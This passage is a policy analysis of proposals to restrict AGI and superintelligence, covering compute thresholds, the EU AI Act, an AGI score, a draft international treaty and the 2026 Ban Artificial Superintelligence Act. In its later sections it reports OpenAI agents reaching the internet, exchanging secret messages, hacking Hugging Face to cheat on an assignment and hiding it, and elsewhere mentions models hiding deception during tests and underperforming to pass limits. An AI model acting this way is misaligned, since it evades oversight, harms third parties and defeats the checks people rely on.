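Regulators could argue for months over whether an agent is expert-level, but a FLOP count is a number and leaves less room for dispute. Aguirre accepts that the measure is indirect, because it uses training compute as a proxy for ability and ability as a proxy for risk. More compute has reliably improved models' scores on the tasks they are trained for, and has usually brought new abilities, though nobody can predict which.

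The relationship between training compute and capability is much looser across different kinds of system. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, yet it is far better at predicting protein structures. This suits his proposal, because a compute cap would hardly affect narrow systems. But it also means that a model trained with little compute isn't necessarily harmless.

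The European Union's AI Act already uses compute this way. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning one that could affect the whole European market. The model's developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is less risky than presumed, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model because of other evidence, such as how many people use it. The Commission treats its lower figure of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, in much the same way. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, which exceeds the lower figure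 but isn't general-purpose because it does only one kind of task.

Errors matter less when crossing a threshold brings extra duties than when it brings a ban. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. If some of them were harmless, the European rule made their developers do some testing and paperwork, while a ban at the same level would have kept the models from the public. Aguirre's proposal would require registration from 10²⁵ FLOP and impose a ban above 10²⁷. Better algorithms would gradually make both thresholds less useful.

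### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, takes a simpler approach and gives no number. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The preamble defines superintelligence in the usual way, by comparison with human abilities.

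The early signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later signed.

This is a request for a moratorium, because it includes conditions for ending the halt. It would restrict less than Aguirre's proposal, since it doesn't mention AGI or limit today's general models. Its brevity probably made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign. But a law would need to specify what companies must stop doing before they reach superintelligence, and how inspectors could check that they had stopped.

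### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how close a system is to that level, the paper uses a leading psychological theory of human intelligence to divide thinking into ten domains, and adapts the kinds of test psychologists give people. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

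| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it stopped learning when its training ended. It could use a long document during a conversation, but it retained nothing for the next one.

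*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* combines the same domain scores differently. In an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. The alternative combines a range of averages, including strict ones in which a single zero makes the whole result zero. It gives GPT-5 about 24 percent, less than half its original score.

Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 percent. Khoja and Hiscott argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps and that only long-term memory needs a breakthrough. Khoja, who helped create the score, gave a publicly released model a 50 percent chance of scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. The research firm Forrester declares in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just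 Barely Competent* (2026) that OpenAI's Astra has already met the firm's own definition of AGI.

A score like this would make a poor legal limit because people grade much of it by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to produce different totals. That variation is tolerable in research, but if the law banned models that scored above 90 percent, a developer whose model was near the limit could look for an expert who would score it below 90.

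The total score is also easy to lower without making a model safer. A model that could neither see nor hear would score at most 80 percent, but it might still be very good at hacking, since code is text. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that companies will train on the test questions to raise their scores. Under a legal limit, companies would instead want low scores and could train a model to answer badly.

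The score's biggest weakness as a limit is that it measures resemblance to an educated adult rather than danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one able to engineer a pandemic germ and another able to do AI research without human help. A limit on the total score could miss both. The separate domain scores might be more useful. For example, a regulator could require approval for any model that keeps learning after its release, since a safety test shows less about a system that will later change.

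### How much narrow AI can deliver

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. To improve nuclear physics, he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there are already plenty of human physicists who could use better tools. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models at GPT-4's level could drive 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if developers never trained anything bigger.

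Specialised systems have had major successes. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the same year, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat a leading conventional weather forecast on 97 percent of the measures its makers tested. Both systems learned from large sets of past data, and there was a clear way to score their predictions.

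Until recently, mathematics looked like another subject best suited to specialized AI. In 2024, two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models reached gold. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

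Agents that work for days on research mathematics with little supervision are close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent. His speed limit might still have allowed them. If each agent ran at the computing speed GPT-4 needed to keep pace with a person, all 10,000 together would have run at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is just within the limit, though faster agents would have exceeded it.

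The medical evidence supports Aguirre's proposal better. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. In the design Microsoft first described in 2025, general language models act as a panel of doctors who question one another and choose tests. Aguirre's test would probably allow MAI-DxO, because the system is general and expert but leaves treatment to people, whereas a ban on everything except narrow AI would rule it out. He recommends this kind of design, in which several parts communicate in language that people can check.

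Keeping only narrow AI would give up a good deal, including much of what AI now does for mathematics. Keeping Aguirre's wider category of tools would give up less, and the loss would be mainly in work that needs long stretches of independent effort. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". But people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI would have cured will not get those rewards. How much that matters depends on how likely AGI is to cause a disaster, which nobody has reliably estimated.

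### A lawyer's case for naming precursors

Some campaigners want to define an AGI ban by the outcome they fear, for example by banning AI that could lead to human extinction. A lawyer's 2025 forum post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that this can't work because a court can establish an outcome only after it happens, and no courts would exist after human extinction.

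Courts can work with vague definitions in ordinary cases because society survives their mistakes. A judge who confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible injustice, but only to a few people. A company developing AGI could obey the letter of a ban while avoiding most of it, as a multinational might do with tax. According to the post, a ban that companies have "80% avoided" would leave the world in too much danger.

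The lawyer's remedy is to ban precursor capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. A developer would be liable for building a system with any of these abilities, regardless of the developer's intent or whether anyone was harmed.

The post cites nuclear rules as a model, including the inspectors' figure of 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. That figure is a working rule, not a treaty limit, but the comparison still supports the general point that inspectors need something to measure. They can weigh uranium, but there is no agreed way to measure systematic deception, and a model that is good at deceiving might hide this during the test.

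Aguirre's proposal avoids the main objection because his caps and licences apply before any harm. It is more vulnerable to the objection about vagueness, since a company's lawyers could dispute the meaning of "narrow", "weak" and "passive". The lawyer also warns that compute caps are a crude measure that companies will learn to get around. That is probably true, but a regulator can check planned compute before training begins, whereas it can test for deception only once the model exists. A workable ban would probably need both compute caps and tests for deception.

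### The case against restricting the technology itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

Their main argument is that benefits and risks come mostly from using AI, and that use spreads slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Hospitals have a further reason to be slow, because one widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds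 of cases in practice.

If change is that gradual, governments have time to regulate each use as it develops, as they do with medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to draw lines between uses and to prepare generally for accidents and attacks. They think drastic limits on the technology would make things worse, partly by concentrating it in a few companies and leaving everyone dependent on the same few models.

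Aguirre has a reasonable answer to the concern about concentration. His caps would bind only the handful of companies able to use 10²⁷ FLOP, and he expects the caps to shift investment towards smaller, more specialised systems. His licences are harder to defend on this point, because a large company can afford audits and safety cases more easily than a start-up.

Slow adoption also weakens one of the strongest objections to Aguirre's plan. If society needs decades to absorb the models it already has, it loses less by going without stronger ones for a while.

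The speed of adoption matters much less for some of the harms that worry Aguirre. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it can benefit from a new model, but a criminal can use that model to break into the hospital's computers on the day it comes out. A system that its developer can't control could do damage before the developer has sold it to anybody.

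## A draft treaty against superintelligence and what would wear it down

A government that wants to prevent uncontrollable AI needs other governments to prevent it too. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would justify a halt, which might last for decades.

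The United States and China would have to lead the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others carry on, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### What the limits would stop

The draft relies on compute thresholds, and they are far below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

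| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the run beforehand, show inspectors the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The top limit is low enough that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited training compute instead and set the limit cautiously.

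People could still use the chatbots they already have, and companies could keep their chips and buy new ones. Most narrow systems would be well below the limits. AlphaFold's training would have been too small to need reporting. The treaty's technical body could also approve larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. In effect, the draft would try to hold general AI at roughly its level when the treaty began, while narrow AI kept improving.

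### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The draft treaty would give each member 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site. Members would also have to give the technical body a register of these chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

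Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The threshold also fits the training limits, since a cluster of that size needs about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴. A secret forbidden run would therefore be possible but very slow. The rule limits computing power, not the number of chips, so five of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed it.

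At declared sites, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. They could use cameras and power meters, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so slow cables between the chips would allow people to run models but not train them. If inspectors still couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

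Large sites are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track, since most come from a handful of factories. Existing chips are the bigger problem, particularly those smuggled into China, because their locations won't appear in sales records.

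### Inspections and force

The draft borrows challenge inspections for suspected cheating from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, while the draft requires its whole Executive Council to agree. That council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

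Other provisions partly make up for this. Inspectors would be at declared sites all the time, and the two countries would keep spying on each other. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and treat any contract that silenced them as void. But if a satellite or an informant pointed to an undeclared site, the country that owned it could still keep inspectors out.

The draft is unusually explicit about force. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb that country's chips, whether or not the country had joined the treaty. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the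 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although a government determined to leave might not comply.

### The ban on some research

Article VIII restricts research, including work that needs very little compute. It covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train powerful models on scattered computers outside the monitored sites;
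- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

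That exemption is less clear than it looks, because a method invented for one task can turn out to be useful for many others. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from a 2017 paper by Google researchers who tested it mainly on translation. A regulator at the time could easily have classed it as application-specific. The ban on better chips isn't selective, since narrow and general AI run on the same chips.

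Scientists would give up a good deal of freedom. A student who found a more efficient way to train a language model might have to report it through a secure channel and tell nobody else. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in related fields, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In the United States, the ban would also face a constitutional challenge, because judges in the encryption cases treated source code as speech.

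Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include restrictions on it because they think the compute limit would fail without them.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to an amount of compute C, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by k every year. After t years, a run at the limit can achieve what would have taken C × kᵗ when the treaty began. It can match what a run R times larger than the limit would have achieved at the start after log R ÷ log k years.

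Scher and colleagues use a k of 3, based on a March 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a k between 5.3 and 1.8. The table shows how long it would be before a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match larger runs that used the methods available on the treaty's first day.

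| Forbidden run | If k is 1.8 | If k is 3 | If k is 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU presumes a systemic risk | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs of 2025 | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 4.1 years |

With a k of 3, after just over two years a legal run would match one made at the start with ten times the permitted compute. The reporting threshold weakens at the same rate. After 4.2 years, a run of 10²² FLOP that nobody had to report would match one the treaty banned at the start. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so by this arithmetic a developer could have matched it within the limit by December 2025, a month after the draft came out.

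These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues measured how well models released up to 2023 predicted text. AI agents couldn't do much of the research then, so progress may be faster now. A treaty could also slow it, because developers find many improvements by experimenting with large models. Some methods may also help large runs more than small ones, so a run at the limit might gain less than the table suggests.

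The obvious remedy is to lower the limit every year. The head of the technical body could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall. With a k of 3, it would drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and about 1 after two and a half. Inspectors would soon be looking for single chips, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

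They would therefore rather reduce k itself. If the research ban brought k down to 1.2, it would take more than 12 years before a training run within the legal limit could match what a run ten times over the limit can do now. Nobody knows whether a ban could achieve that. A few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre, and they might make a sudden discovery. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

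### Ways around a limit on training

The draft limits training but leaves people fairly free to run the models they have. This made more sense in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence just by running. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends longer on them, or if thousands of copies work together, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Once a company has trained the model behind such agents, the training limits don't restrict how many copies it runs.

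Scher and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They wrote that if models became able to automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran them, which would require more intrusive checks. A treaty signed now would probably have to include such controls from the start.

Developers can also copy from a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to improve six smaller models, including one with 32 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so even if every example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take that model only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft would let anyone do this without reporting it. It counts only the computation that adjusts the new model's weights, whereas Aguirre's proposal would also count the stronger model's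 training.

Nobody can take back open weights that people have already downloaded. The draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models. But 16 H100s, which nobody would have to register, could do that much training in about ten weeks. Companies have also released much stronger open-weight models since November 2025, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each such release raises the level of AI that a later treaty would have to leave in circulation.

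Countries outside the treaty could continue larger training runs if they had the chips. Members would refuse to sell them any, and could attack their data centres as a last resort. The threat might work against a small country, but carrying it out against one with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. If Russia or India stayed out, members might have to choose between tolerating that country's AI programme and risking war.

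### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, and would have to agree that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single AI project under international supervision. The draft has no end date, so the halt would continue until members agreed to relax it.

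*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, looks at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. It finds that none specified what would have to be true for the treaty to have achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

Finke judges conditions for ending the ban by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can see whether they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is much more relevant, but experts would argue about how much was enough, and companies would push for a lenient interpretation. If the ban ended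 after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members hadn't agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A country could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members could still respond if an outsider began to catch up.

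An end date would probably make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also give more power to whoever wanted the treaty to fail. By blocking agreement, a member would end the halt under Finke's version, whereas the halt would continue under the 2025 draft. Five years is also a long time to keep a compute limit fixed. With a k of 3, a training run at the legal limit would by then match one 243 times larger at the start, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the 2025 draft's limit. Finke acknowledges that a compute limit alone wouldn't stop AI from improving.

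### How much power governments would gain

One objection to a treaty that provides for registering chips, questioning scientists and bombing is that it gives governments too much power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* answers this objection on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism, and that the ban would apply to governments too. It also argues that enforcement needn't affect most people's lives, because advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips.

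Scher and colleagues think narrow legal powers, shared control and openness about enforcement would limit abuse of a treaty. They add that the alternative could be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

This defence is convincing for the rules on chips, which would mostly affect companies that own data centres. It is weaker for the rules on research, which would let officials punish people for publishing ideas. A government could use the same powers against a scientist it disliked for other reasons. The draft also does nothing to stop governments from using existing AI for surveillance, because it restricts making new models much more than using old ones.

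The treaty's military powers have a flaw. The Executive Council is supposed to review every attack and could punish a member that abused its rights, but its decisions must be unanimous, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. A smaller country would have to trust these two rivals to restrain each other.

Delay makes the objection stronger. As long as advanced AI needs a large data centre, inspectors can leave nearly everyone alone. If better methods let people build it with a few chips, enforcing the same ban would require watching ordinary people much more closely.

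### Governments' positions in late 2026

The draft depends on the United States and China, and neither has endorsed anything like it. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that this put him at odds with the heads of the leading American AI companies. Ten days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had urged companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported him.

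Other governments want binding rules, though not necessarily a halt. The day before Trump's speech, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries, most of them European, backed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for compulsory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The United States and China didn't sign.

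On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that international discussions "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Russia's representative said that each country should decide on its own controls. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify compliance (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

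China's stated position is more favourable to international rules than America's. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and for giving development and safety equal weight, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as calling for shared global governance. China had also issued a new version of its AI safety framework on 14 September. But giving development equal weight does not mean agreeing to stop it, and China declined to join the 21 countries. While the United States refuses to negotiate, nobody can find out which limits China would accept.

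Governments have made more progress on smaller steps. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in the autumn. On 9 November governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). The declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also says that advanced AI should be "widely available to all". On 24 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for further measures, including common verification methods and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

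Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their treaty. The first two include sharing information about AI risks, and the third includes negotiations on a training limit. The Trump administration has shown no interest in such negotiations, although some members of Congress want the United States to ban superintelligence at home and seek agreements abroad.

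## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. President Trump had rejected international control of AI at the UN the day before. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, along with any system that shows certain warning signs of it. It would also pause work on the largest models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for them.

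### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, gave two tests. A system counted if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counted if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

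The first test is harder to meet in the bill as introduced. A system now has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The second test covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Dropping "match" excludes systems that are only as good as people, which is roughly what AGI means. This could matter soon, since the research firm Forrester already thinks OpenAI's Astra meets its definition of AGI. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" excludes more systems. One that beat people at programming, mathematics and medical diagnosis, but was worse at most other tasks, might have met the first wording but wouldn't meet the second.

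A court would still have trouble with the new wording. To decide what counts as "most" tasks, it would need a list of them, and planning a holiday could count as one task or twenty. "Human" performance could mean an average adult's or the best expert's, and today's models beat the average adult at many written tasks.

### Six precursor characteristics

A system that isn't superintelligent can still be illegal under the bill if it has a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The libertarian magazine Reason, which examined the text in November, reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, which include the ability to:

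- "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development";
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- give "uplift", or meaningful help, to somebody designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' announcement of 3 September also listed subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

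The Act would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these characteristics. Deploying includes using the system inside the company that made it, so a developer couldn't comply by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

This line is based on capabilities, and it follows the lawyer's advice to name precursors instead of waiting for the outcome people fear. It also undoes much of the change to the definition. A system that matched capable people at most cognitive tasks could presumably do AI research, since people already do it, and could certainly deceive somebody. The bill would therefore probably still ban AGI, even though it no longer calls it superintelligence.

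### The pause and the new department

The pause applies to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. American developers who reach that threshold would have to stop work at once, whereas the European Union imposes extra duties at almost the same threshold.

The pause has no end date. Stan reports that it would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are fairly easy to check, but they have little to do with whether AI has become safer. A president could end the pause sooner by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty, as already happens unintentionally in most government departments.

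Any judgement about safety would come after the pause. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor leading models from development onwards and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

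The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. This may be its hardest job. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the released model was still very good at hacking. If an inspector treated the remaining ability as a precursor characteristic, Moonshot's effort would have made no legal difference.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forcing a company to dissolve.

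*Reason* objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly speaking, people are reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. AI developers know that training sometimes produces abilities nobody predicted, so a prosecutor might call almost any very large training run reckless. But a law that punished only intentional violations would discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities in their own models, because a company that hadn't looked could say it never meant to build them.

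### What would stay legal

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A program that looks for tumours in X-rays fits his description. It does one kind of task, its training normally takes far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can't hack or deceive. AlphaFold would be allowed for the same reasons.

The bill could still ban a narrow model. A model that designs proteins may help a vaccine maker and also help somebody alter a virus. If the second use counts as uplift for biological weapons, the bill would ban the model regardless of its size. Nearly any good biology tool gives a weapon designer some help, so whether a tool was banned would depend on how much help the department would tolerate.

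Some medical systems, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO, were designed to run on general language models. Diagnosing patients would still be legal under the bill, but using those models might not be. The bill's effect on medicine therefore depends a good deal on whether breakthroughs come from systems like AlphaFold or systems like MAI-DxO.

The bill would restrict leading general models much more. The largest training runs are already well above the threshold, so developers would have to stop work on their successors. The pause alone might allow today's models to stay in use, but the rule on precursors might not, since many of these models are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Because the rule covers possession, an American who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro might have to delete it.

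### Is the ban on today's models a mistake?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the sponsors have described current AI as illegal without admitting it. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are abilities the bill lists.

Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

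The argument about "automate" isn't conclusive. Judges interpret a law's text and give press releases little weight, and they could decide that automating "the process" of AI research means doing the whole job, from choosing the question to checking the result. Under that reading, a model that only writes the code and runs the experiments would be legal, at least until it became much better. The argument about hacking is stronger, because AI systems have already hacked real companies.

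The sponsors rely on the same incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in July and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment, and had tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI broke into other companies' systems.

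Casar complains that "cutting-edge AI technology is less regulated than the average food truck". He and Sanders also accuse the companies of breaking their word. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development in similar circumstances. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to do so.

If companies can't control the models they already have, a law that exempted all of those models would fail to address the problem the sponsors describe. So the bill's effect on current AI looks more like its purpose than a drafting mistake. But this makes Casar's assurance about what stays legal less comforting. People would probably lose tools they now use for programming, mathematics and some kinds of medicine, which is a large loss to weigh against the danger.

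Some employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. They know the technology and may have something to lose by speaking, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

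The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors deserved credit for pushing Congress to act, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Earlier in September, Steinhauser had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping.

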